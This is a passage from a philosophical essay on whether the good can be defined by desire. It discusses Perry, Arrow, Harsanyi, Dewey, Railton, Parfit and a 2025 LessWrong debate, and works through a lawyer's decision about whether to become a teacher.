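The rule works well when nobody has to lose. Suppose the sisters have decided to sell, and two buyers make offers that are identical except that one is $20,000 higher. Accepting the higher offer fulfils every interest that the lower one would, and some others. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and very few people object to such changes.

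But in most disputes, neither side's interests include the other's. If two hundred villagers want a road across a farmer's field and the farmer wants to keep the field, Perry's rule can't rank the two interests, just as it couldn't rank the addict's craving against his health. The farmer is part of the village, but the road would fulfil the other villagers' interests and defeat his, so the interests it fulfils don't include his.

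Counting the interests on each side wouldn't settle the matter. Perry grants that there is more suffering when bombs hit a whole city than when they hurt one person, but he denies that the population therefore "suffers more". Two hundred mild wishes for a quicker drive to work might matter less than one farmer's livelihood. Inclusiveness doesn't help the sisters either, because every option denies at least one of them something that another option would have given her.

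### A majority that goes round in a circle

The sisters could vote on the options two at a time. Ana and Cleo prefer selling to renting, so selling beats renting by two votes to one. Ana and Bea prefer renting to keeping, so renting beats keeping. But Bea and Cleo prefer keeping to selling, so keeping beats selling, and every option loses to another.

If "better" meant "preferred by most of the sisters", selling would be better than renting, renting better than keeping, and keeping better than selling. No option would be best, because a majority would always prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. They can occur even when each person's ranking is consistent, as each sister's is. This is another reason to doubt that we can treat "the aggregate of all persons" as one large person with desires.

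The sisters could reach a decision by voting on two options first and then putting the winner against the third, but the option left until last would always win. If they started with selling against renting, selling would win and then lose to keeping, so Cleo would get her way if she chose the order.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting procedure can remove the difficulty altogether. With three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking must violate at least one of three modest conditions: no single person always gets their way, an option that everyone prefers to another ranks above it, and the overall ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

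### Harsanyi's theorem

Rankings leave out how much people care. Cleo might like selling almost as much as keeping the house, while Ana might think renting is nearly as bad as keeping it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine preferences when we have more information of this kind. He made three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, are consistent in the way that the standard theory of choice under risk requires. We can then give each outcome a number, called its utility for that person, so that they always prefer the gamble with the higher average utility.
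2. The overall ranking of what is better for the group is consistent in the same way.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, they are equally good overall.

To find Cleo's utilities, we could give 1 to keeping the house, which she likes best, and 0 to renting it out, which she likes least. If she is indifferent between selling for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of keeping the house and a 10% chance of renting it out, selling has a utility of 0.9 for her.

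Harsanyi's conclusion was that the overall value W of an option must be a weighted sum of its utilities for each person, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Under the third assumption, two options with the same utility for every person have the same overall value, so overall value depends only on people's utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two options. Under the first assumption, each person's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two options. Under the second, the overall value of the toss is the average of the options' overall values. For both averages to hold for every pair of options, overall value must be calculated by multiplying each person's utility by a fixed weight and adding the results.

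This result is remarkable because none of the assumptions involves adding anything up. The second assumption is the most controversial. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it ignores fairness. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good overall. Many people think it is better to toss a coin than simply to give the kidney to the first patient. Harsanyi's second assumption implies that the coin toss is no better, because its value is the average of two equal values.

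Harsanyi's three assumptions also don't determine the weights, so a person's weight could be zero or negative. We can make every weight positive by adding the assumption that an option is better overall whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, but the weights could still be unequal.

Equal weights wouldn't settle the matter either, because each person's utilities have no natural scale. If we double all of Bea's numbers, they describe exactly the same preferences, including all her preferences between gambles. But the totals change:

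| | Ana | Bea | Cleo | Total | Total with Bea's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rent out | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Keep | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Selling is best with the original numbers, but renting is best if Bea's are doubled. To know which column to use, we would have to know whether Bea cares about the house twice as much as her sisters do, and we can't learn that from any choice she makes for herself, even between gambles.

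Perry thought comparing the strength of different people's interests made no sense, because he defined the strength of an interest by how it competes with the same person's other interests. Measuring strength by physical effort would be worse, since an elephant's weakest interest would then be far stronger than a human's strongest.

Harsanyi was more optimistic. He pointed out that people compare one another's desires all the time, and thought they did it by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. A mother who has one concert ticket and two children usually has some idea which of them wants it more. She can look at how they talk about the concert, what they would give up for it and how they reacted when they missed the last one. This seems to be real evidence, though it depends on her children's minds working in broadly similar ways. But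 it is much less precise than the numbers in the table, and people who imagine themselves in someone else's position may bring their own tastes with them.

### Desires to hurt other people

Even if we could compare the strength of people's desires perfectly, a sum would still include desires that most people think should count for nothing. If a thousand people each want, with a strength of 1, to see a man humiliated in public, and he wants to avoid it with a strength of 300, the total desire to see him humiliated outweighs his desire to avoid it by 1,000 to 300.

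A defender of the sum might reply that many other people hate cruelty and that their desires count too. Perry dealt with the addict's craving in the same way. But this reply makes the wrongness of humiliating the man depend on how many people object and how strongly. It would fail if he lived in a town where everyone else enjoyed the spectacle.

In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, when defining what is good for everyone. He argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. He still counted a malicious person as a member of the moral community and excluded only their malicious preferences.

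Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences is attractive, but it changes what the theorem supports. Suppose a sadist prefers the crueller of two options, and the options are the same for everyone else because the victim is in a coma and would never know. If every weight is positive, a sum of people's actual preferences ranks the crueller option higher. After Harsanyi's exclusion, the two are equally good. The utilities he adds up therefore represent what people would want without their malice, rather than what they actually want.

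If good is defined only by what people desire, it is hard to see how we could justify excluding malicious desires. We can't exclude them for being weak, because they may be very strong. Full information might not weaken them either, since a sadist may understand his victim's suffering extremely well. He may also be glad that he is a sadist, so we can't exclude his desire as one he would rather not have.

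The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what people themselves have or do, from external preferences, which are about what happens to others. If we counted only personal preferences, we could ignore the crowd's wish to see the man humiliated without judging the wish bad. But we would also have to ignore a grandmother's wish for her grandson to recover from an illness. And a sadist might say that his preference is personal, because he wants the thrill of watching.

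Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill is more convincing than this rule. Because goodwill is itself a kind of desire, we could define what is good overall as what someone with equal goodwill towards everyone would want. This still defines good by desire, but it gives authority to a benevolent person's desires and none to the sadist's. The sadist could fairly ask why, and it would not be enough to answer that somebody wants it that way, because he wants it otherwise.

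## Whether the definition can help people choose their goals

People with no wish to hurt anyone can also ask why a desire should settle anything. Nadia, a lawyer, is thinking of retraining as a teacher and asks a friend what would be good for her. The friend, who defines good by desire, answers that it is whatever she desires. But Nadia probably asked because she has no settled desire, so her friend has told her to look for something that may not exist yet.

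Nadia is asking what to aim at. The friend's answer would be useful if she already had a goal and wanted to know how to reach it. Someone who longs to live by the sea, for example, can ask which coastal towns she can afford. To decide on a goal, Nadia thinks about classrooms, her mortgage and her daughter's bedtime, and what she wants changes as she thinks. If she studied her desires instead, she would be looking for the result of her deliberation before she had finished it.

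Moore's open question argument concerns what "good" means, and answering it doesn't remove this difficulty. Even if being good for Nadia were the same as being desired by her, in the way that water is H2O, she could know this and still not know what to want.

Defining a person's good by her corrected desires helps her somewhat in choosing goals, because she doesn't already know what she would want with more information. But she can't consult a version of herself who knows everything, so she has to decide which facts to look for and which of her present desires to doubt in the meantime.

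### From the desired to the desirable

In "The Construction of Good", a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), the American philosopher John Dewey argues that when people desire something, they should still ask whether it is desirable. Only a child, he says, tries to settle that question by repeating "I want it". Dewey agrees with desire theorists that nothing has value unless somebody finds satisfaction in it, but he objects that they treat every satisfaction as a value, however it came about. On their view one liking is as good as another, so they have no grounds for telling anyone to cultivate a taste.

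Dewey thinks that calling something desirable is partly a prediction. He compares "That thing has been eaten" with "That thing is edible". We can know the first by watching someone swallow, but to know the second we have to understand the thing's effects on the body well enough to predict what will happen to the next person who eats it. Similarly, a new sofa may be satisfying on the day it arrives, but an owner who calls it satisfactory expects it to keep satisfying her.

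Moore's objection to Mill's comparison of "desirable" with "visible" doesn't apply to Dewey's comparison with "edible", because "edible" usually means "fit to eat" and not just "able to be eaten". But we call food fit to eat because we want to be nourished and not poisoned, and Dewey needs something that similarly explains why we call a goal desirable.

Dewey finds guidance for choosing goals in what people will value later. In his terms, *prizing* a thing is liking it or holding it dear, and *appraising* it is judging it in light of what getting it requires and what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream out of habit and discovers that it gives her stomach aches. She could give it up, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. She imagines each option in some detail, decides that pills would be a nuisance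 and that the lactose-free ice cream tastes just as good, and chooses that. Her judgement amounts to a hypothesis that if she buys this ice cream, certain things will happen and she will value them, and she tests it by eating the ice cream.

By the end, the woman wants something different from what she wanted at the start. McDonald explains in *Dewey's Theory of Values* that Dewey calls a desire formed in this way a "warranted desire". *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics* (1963) sums up the resulting view by saying that desirable things are only some of the things people desire. *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* (1961) interprets Dewey as holding that a catalogue of what people have wanted would be only a sociological report.

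This is more useful to Nadia than her friend's answer. She can ask what a teacher's week is like, what she would have to give up, and whether, taking both into account, she would want to teach, instead of asking what she really wants.

### Burning down a house to roast a pig

Someone might object that Dewey has only explained how to choose means. Inquiry showed the woman how to eat ice cream without getting a stomach ache, but she already wanted the ice cream and dreaded the ache. Dewey answers in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that we can't judge an end sensibly apart from the means of reaching it. He illustrates this with a story from Charles Lamb's comic essay *Upon Roast Pig*.

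In Lamb's story, people have eaten their meat raw for seventy thousand ages. Then Bo-bo, a swineherd's son, plays with fire and burns down the family cottage with a litter of pigs inside. He scorches his fingers on one of the pigs, puts them in his mouth to cool them, and becomes the first person to taste crackling. Soon he and his father are burning their house down whenever they want pork. Their neighbours take up the practice, until somebody discovers that they can cook a pig without burning down a house.

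Dewey points out that if an end has its value independently of the means, Bo-bo's family did nothing absurd, since they wanted roast pork and got it. Burning down the house looks ridiculous only when we count the loss of the house as part of what they chose and compare their method with other ways of cooking a pig.

The story is weaker support for Dewey than it seems. The family presumably also wanted somewhere to live, so a theorist who adds up desires can explain why burning the house was absurd without giving up fixed ends. On Heathwood's view, the pork was good in itself for them, but burning the house to get it was bad all things considered, even if their desire for pork never changed.

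The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a case that supports him better. A man buying a suit normally cares more about whether it is cheap and durable than about whether it is stylish. This time he needs one for job interviews, and he hopes to get a job that pays much more. Perhaps style should count for more, because he has to make a good impression or because he will care about it more once he is richer. Perhaps durability should count for less, because he will need the suit only once. His existing priorities can't settle this, since he formed them while buying suits for other purposes. He has to decide how much each quality matters here, and in deciding he may come to care more about style.

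If Dewey is right about this, people sometimes form their desires by deliberating. Someone who defines good as what the man desires then could not say which suit is good for him until he had made up his mind.

People can deliberate about larger ends in the same way. In *Dewey's moral philosophy*, Welchman (2010) describes a mariner who sees a storm ahead and can choose among three ports. The safest would delay the voyage and cost him money. Another is less safe but quicker. The third is his home port, where he would pay a penalty but the crew could see their families. His immediate end is to reach a port, but he judges each port as a means to what comes after it. If he has time, he can also ask what he can learn about his character from his ranking, and whether he likes it.

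A critic may suspect that this leads to a regress. If the mariner judges the port by the voyage and the voyage by what it will earn him, he seems to need some final end to judge everything else by. Dewey accepts that deliberation has to stop at something people simply hold dear, but not that it must always stop at the same thing. The mariner may take his concern for his crew for granted today and question it next year, much as a carpenter can check any of her rulers while trusting another. This seems a fair description of how people think, though it doesn't ensure that two people who start from different concerns will end up agreeing.

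### Morton White's objection and Sidney Hook's reply

Dewey thought that calling something desirable means more than that people would want it after thinking about it. He said that a judgement about what people should desire makes a claim on future action and has *de jure* force (force by right), which a report of what somebody likes lacks. The philosopher Morton White argued in 1949 that Dewey had not shown where this force comes from.

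White compared desirability with colour. A scarf may look red to me because of the lamp in the shop, but it is red only if it looks red to normal people in normal light. That is more useful to know than how it looks to me now, but it is still only a fact about how the scarf looks, and nobody would infer from it that the scarf ought to look red. White saw no reason why "desirable" should be different if it means "desired by people who have examined the causes and consequences". Calling something desirable would then state only what somebody would want in better conditions.

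Sinclair (2014) points out in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment* that White was arguing against Dewey that no empirical definition of moral judgements can preserve their status as obligations. This is different from the familiar complaint that Dewey tried to derive an "ought" from an "is". Sinclair thinks White was mistaken to treat Dewey's view as a failed theory of obligation.

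Sidney Hook, a former student of Dewey's, replied in 1950 that White had considered judgements about what is desirable apart from the situations in which people make them. Hook argued that we ask whether something is desirable when we have a problem about what to do, usually because our desires conflict or something has gone wrong. Finding out what we would want after examining the alternatives then guides us, because it answers the question we were asking.

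Hook's point even applies to the scarf. If I want one to match my coat, the fact that it is really red gives me a reason to buy it or leave it, though it wouldn't give a reason to someone who wasn't shopping. Facts about informed desire can guide Nadia in the same way, because she wants to choose well and distrusts her present wants. She doesn't need further proof that she ought to care what she would want after looking into teaching.

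But the reply depends on her wanting to choose well, and on which desires she still has after inquiry. A man who enjoys cruelty might study its consequences carefully and still want to be cruel. Dewey's answer to this goes further than Hook's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that before endorsing a desire we should ask whether we, or an impartial observer, could approve of someone who had it, and that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. This standard rules out the cruel man's desire, but it gives authority to sympathetic people, so he can object to it just as he could to Harsanyi's exclusion of malice.

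The debate continued until at least 1996, when White published *Desire and Desirability*, a rejoinder to a reply by Dewey that appeared only after Dewey's death.

### Learning from getting what one wanted

Dewey and Hook describe people who stop and think, but Railton's 1986 article describes how people's wants can improve with very little thought. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk, drinks some and feels worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, a soft drink, and drinks several bottles because he knows the taste from home. By the next morning he feels much better, though he never finds out that he was dehydrated. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or something like it, and after a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he feels that way.

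His wants have moved towards what a fully informed version of him would have recommended, although nobody informed him of anything. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. People tend to keep the wants whose satisfaction turns out well for them and lose the others. He predicts from this that people should generally judge their own good better than outsiders can, and should improve with experience. They should also agree most about what is good in areas of life where they are most alike and where trial and error works without specialist knowledge. For example, almost everyone agrees that it is bad to be cold and hungry, but people disagree a great deal about whether to enter a convent.

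The mechanism works well for drinks because Lonnie gets the result within hours and can try again. It can fail when the harm comes much later, even if people repeat the action thousands of times. A cigarette relieves a craving within minutes and may cause cancer thirty years later, so a smoker who learned only from the quick results would learn to keep smoking. People can also credit a good result to the wrong cause, as Lonnie would have done if he had attributed his recovery to the hotel's pillows.

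People get to try very few careers, and they never find out how the alternative would have gone. An assistant professor who gets tenure, for example, can't compare her life with the one she would have led without it. She may not even learn much from her own past, because people are bad at remembering how happy they used to be.

A worse problem arises when the results of pursuing a goal change the person who judges them. Suppose a woman takes a dull job, suffers for a year, and then stops expecting anything from work. Someone who saw only that she was less frustrated would conclude that she had learned what suits her, but she may instead have resigned herself. Cravings are also a problem, because a person can come to want something more without enjoying it more.

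Contentment can also prevent inquiry from starting. Dewey held that people appraise their wants only when "there is something the matter". *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, which quotes this passage, finds him unclear about how appraisal begins. In some places he writes that enjoying a thing passes "insensibly" into judging it, and in others that people begin to judge only after some felt difficulty. If a difficulty is necessary, the man who grew up in an institution and is happy counting blades of grass may never have a reason to try anything else. Someone else would have to offer him books and company, and would already have to suspect that they were good for him.

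### Parfit's burning hotel

Suppose the feedback has worked, and Nadia correctly believes that she would want to teach if she had full information. Parfit would say she still hasn't learned what she has reason to do.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit imagines that you are in a burning hotel and can save your life only by jumping into a canal. A naturalist might say that you ought to jump, and that this fact is the same as the fact that jumping would best fulfil your informed desires. Parfit objects that the naturalist has told you about your psychology and the effects of jumping, but has not yet told you that you have a reason to jump, which you could also want to know.

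Parfit knew the reply about water and H2O. He accepted that scientists could discover that heat is molecular energy, because our ordinary idea of heat left room for that discovery. But heat could not have turned out to be a shade of blue or a medieval king. He thought facts about what we have reason to do are as different from facts about what would fulfil our desires as heat is from a king.

A naturalist can answer that Parfit has mistaken a difference between two ways of thinking for a difference between two facts. I am describing myself when I think "I would want to jump if I knew everything", but making up my mind when I think "I have reason to jump". The second thought leads to action more directly, so it seems to be about something more. But both thoughts could be true because of the same facts about the fire, the canal and me. Parfit agreed that natural facts give people reasons, as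 the fire gives me a reason to leave the hotel. He and the naturalist disagree about whether there is a further, non-natural fact that the fire *counts in favour* of leaving.

This can make a practical difference. Everyone agrees that you should jump, but the two sides disagree about another of Parfit's cases. A man knows that unless he takes some medicine, he will die young and lose many happy years. He has thought about this carefully and vividly, and he still has no desire to take it. Parfit says that he has a strong reason to take it anyway. Anyone who grounds reasons in informed desires has to deny this or find some other desire of the man's that the medicine would serve.

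The naturalist's reply therefore works best for people who already care about something relevant. If Nadia cares about her old age, she can treat the facts about her pension as reasons without settling whether they depend on a non-natural fact. If she were wholly indifferent to her old age, even after imagining it fully, Parfit, unlike the naturalist, could still tell her that she was making a mistake. This favors Parfit's view only if there are such mistakes, which is what he and the naturalist disagree about.

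### Albert and the sadist

A similar argument began in November 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, the post that started it, the researcher John Wentworth rejects defining goodness as whatever humans value. He thinks that people who redefine a common word nearly always keep using it in the old sense. To test for this, he suggests replacing the word with an invented one, such as "Bixness", wherever they use it. Someone who meant only "what people want" should find that the replacement loses nothing they meant to say.

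Wentworth thinks people can find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which feel "yummy", meaning that they arouse longing. His examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. People learned what they call goodness from parents, teachers, religions and films, mostly as lessons about what they ought to value. Some of these lessons, such as not stealing, make life easier for everybody. Others seem designed to make children easier to manage. In many times and places, people taught that men should not be attracted to men, which mostly left gay men still attracted to men but ashamed of it.

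Wentworth would like to advise people to follow what they actually value, but he expects some of them to do it stupidly. His example is Albert, who discards everything he learned about goodness and does whatever feels appealing at the moment. Albert cheats people when it suits him and is surprised when they shut him out. He doesn't plan, so after a few years he is broke. In other versions he ends up unemployed, in prison or very ill. Wentworth advises checking what each part of conventional goodness is useful for before giving it up, because people need a good deal of it to get what they want in the long run.

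Anyone who defines good by desire can accept this. Albert prizes things without appraising them, and his later desires count against what he did. Wentworth's test of imagining things is less reliable, because people often overestimate how much getting something will change their lives. He grants that we can't easily access our own values and sometimes realize only afterwards that we cared very little about something.

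One commenter doubted that longing was the right measure. He holds "help sick friends" as a considered value, but he is mostly annoyed when he imagines buying a friend's groceries and delivering them. Another commenter described a twelve-year-old girl who learned from older teenagers to long for the style of clothing they wear, so her values are harder to separate from other people's lessons than the post suggests. Wentworth answered that she truly values the style if it appeals to her in itself, but not if she feels only anxiety or a wish to be liked.

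Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, raised the difficult case of a man who gets great pleasure from torturing animals, though everyone has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth's position seems to imply that the man should obey them only when that lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth replied that the man would have practical reasons to hold back, since other people hate cruelty to animals and he probably wants to keep his friends. But Wentworth said that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should torture lots of them. He thinks people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the one universal good.

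That may explain why some people resist it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The practical reasons also disappear if the man can keep his hobby secret. Wentworth's position is as consistent as Perry's relational account of value, but it gives the sadist no new reason to stop. A third commenter showed that other people can still act on their own values. Based on his, the commenter would want the man to have simulated animals and would want people to prevent him from harming real ones.

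Wei Dai drew a more cautious lesson. He treats both his longings and what he learned about goodness as possible sources of his "real values", which he expects to identify only after much more philosophy. Until then, he tries to keep his options open and avoid anything that might turn out to be terrible, such as denying a strong desire or committing an atrocity. Other members answered Wentworth that month in posts including "The Ambiguity Of 'Human Values' Is A Feature, Not A Bug" and "In Defense of Goodness". Judging by their titles, the forum was far from agreeing to drop either idea.

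### Whether Nadia should leave the law

Nadia's decision is more ordinary. She earns $150,000 a year at her firm and would earn $62,000 as a teacher, after a year of unpaid training. She has a husband, Tom, and a six-year-old daughter.

If what is good for Nadia is what she desires, or would desire on reflection, she can set some considerations aside. Her father thinks the law is more respectable, but his opinion affects what is good for her only to the extent that she cares about it or about him. Her friends say teaching is a noble profession, but its nobility does not make it good for her if it would never appeal to her. The definition gives definite results here, though people who believe in objective goods would reject them.

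Many of her other questions become empirical. She would like to be home for dinner, so she needs to know how many evenings teachers spend marking. She should also find out whether she wants to teach or only wants to get away from her present boss, perhaps by asking herself whether she would still want to teach if she moved to another department. She can talk to lawyers who became teachers, including some who went back to the law. She can also help in a classroom on Friday afternoons for a term, which would give her the kind of quick, repeated feedback that Lonnie got from soft drinks, although not about her pension.

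Lamb's story is useful to her here. If all she wanted was more time with her daughter, leaving the profession might be like burning down the house to roast the pig. Her firm would let her work four days a week. After her inquiries, she estimates how far each course would satisfy her three main desires, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Income | Evenings with her daughter | Work she finds worthwhile |
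|---|---|---|---|
| Stay full time | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Work four days a week | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Teach | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If the three desires matter to her equally, teaching comes first with 18 points, ahead of the four-day week with 16 and staying full time with 13. If income matters twice as much as each of the others, the four-day week comes first with 23, ahead of teaching with 22 and staying full time with 21. Staying full time comes first only if income matters more than four times as much as each of the others. So her inquiries have very probably ruled out the life she leads now, without anyone telling her what she ought to want.

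Choosing between the other two is harder. The four-day week beats teaching if income matters to her more than about 1.7 times as much as each of the other desires. She might find that she already has a settled view about this, perhaps because she has twice turned down a bonus to keep a case she believed in. But perhaps she formed her attitude to money at twenty-five, when she was paying off loans, and like the man buying a suit she now has to decide how much it should matter. In that case she can't find the answer in her desires, because she is still forming the desire that would supply it. Waiting to see which life she approves of may not help either, since she could come to approve of whichever one she leads.

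Her choice also affects Tom, who will have to give up his plan to work part time if she takes the pay cut. Her friend's definition implies that teaching may be good for her and bad for him, but it doesn't settle which of them should give way.

Suppose, finally, that Nadia realizes she has stayed at the firm for years mainly because she wants to earn more than her brother. Her friend can help her ask where this desire came from, what she has given up for it, and whether she would still have it after an honest talk with her brother. Very often that would weaken the desire. But she might still have it, and still ask whether outdoing him is worth another twenty years of her life. Using the definition, her friend could then tell her only how much she wants it and what else she wants, which she already knows.
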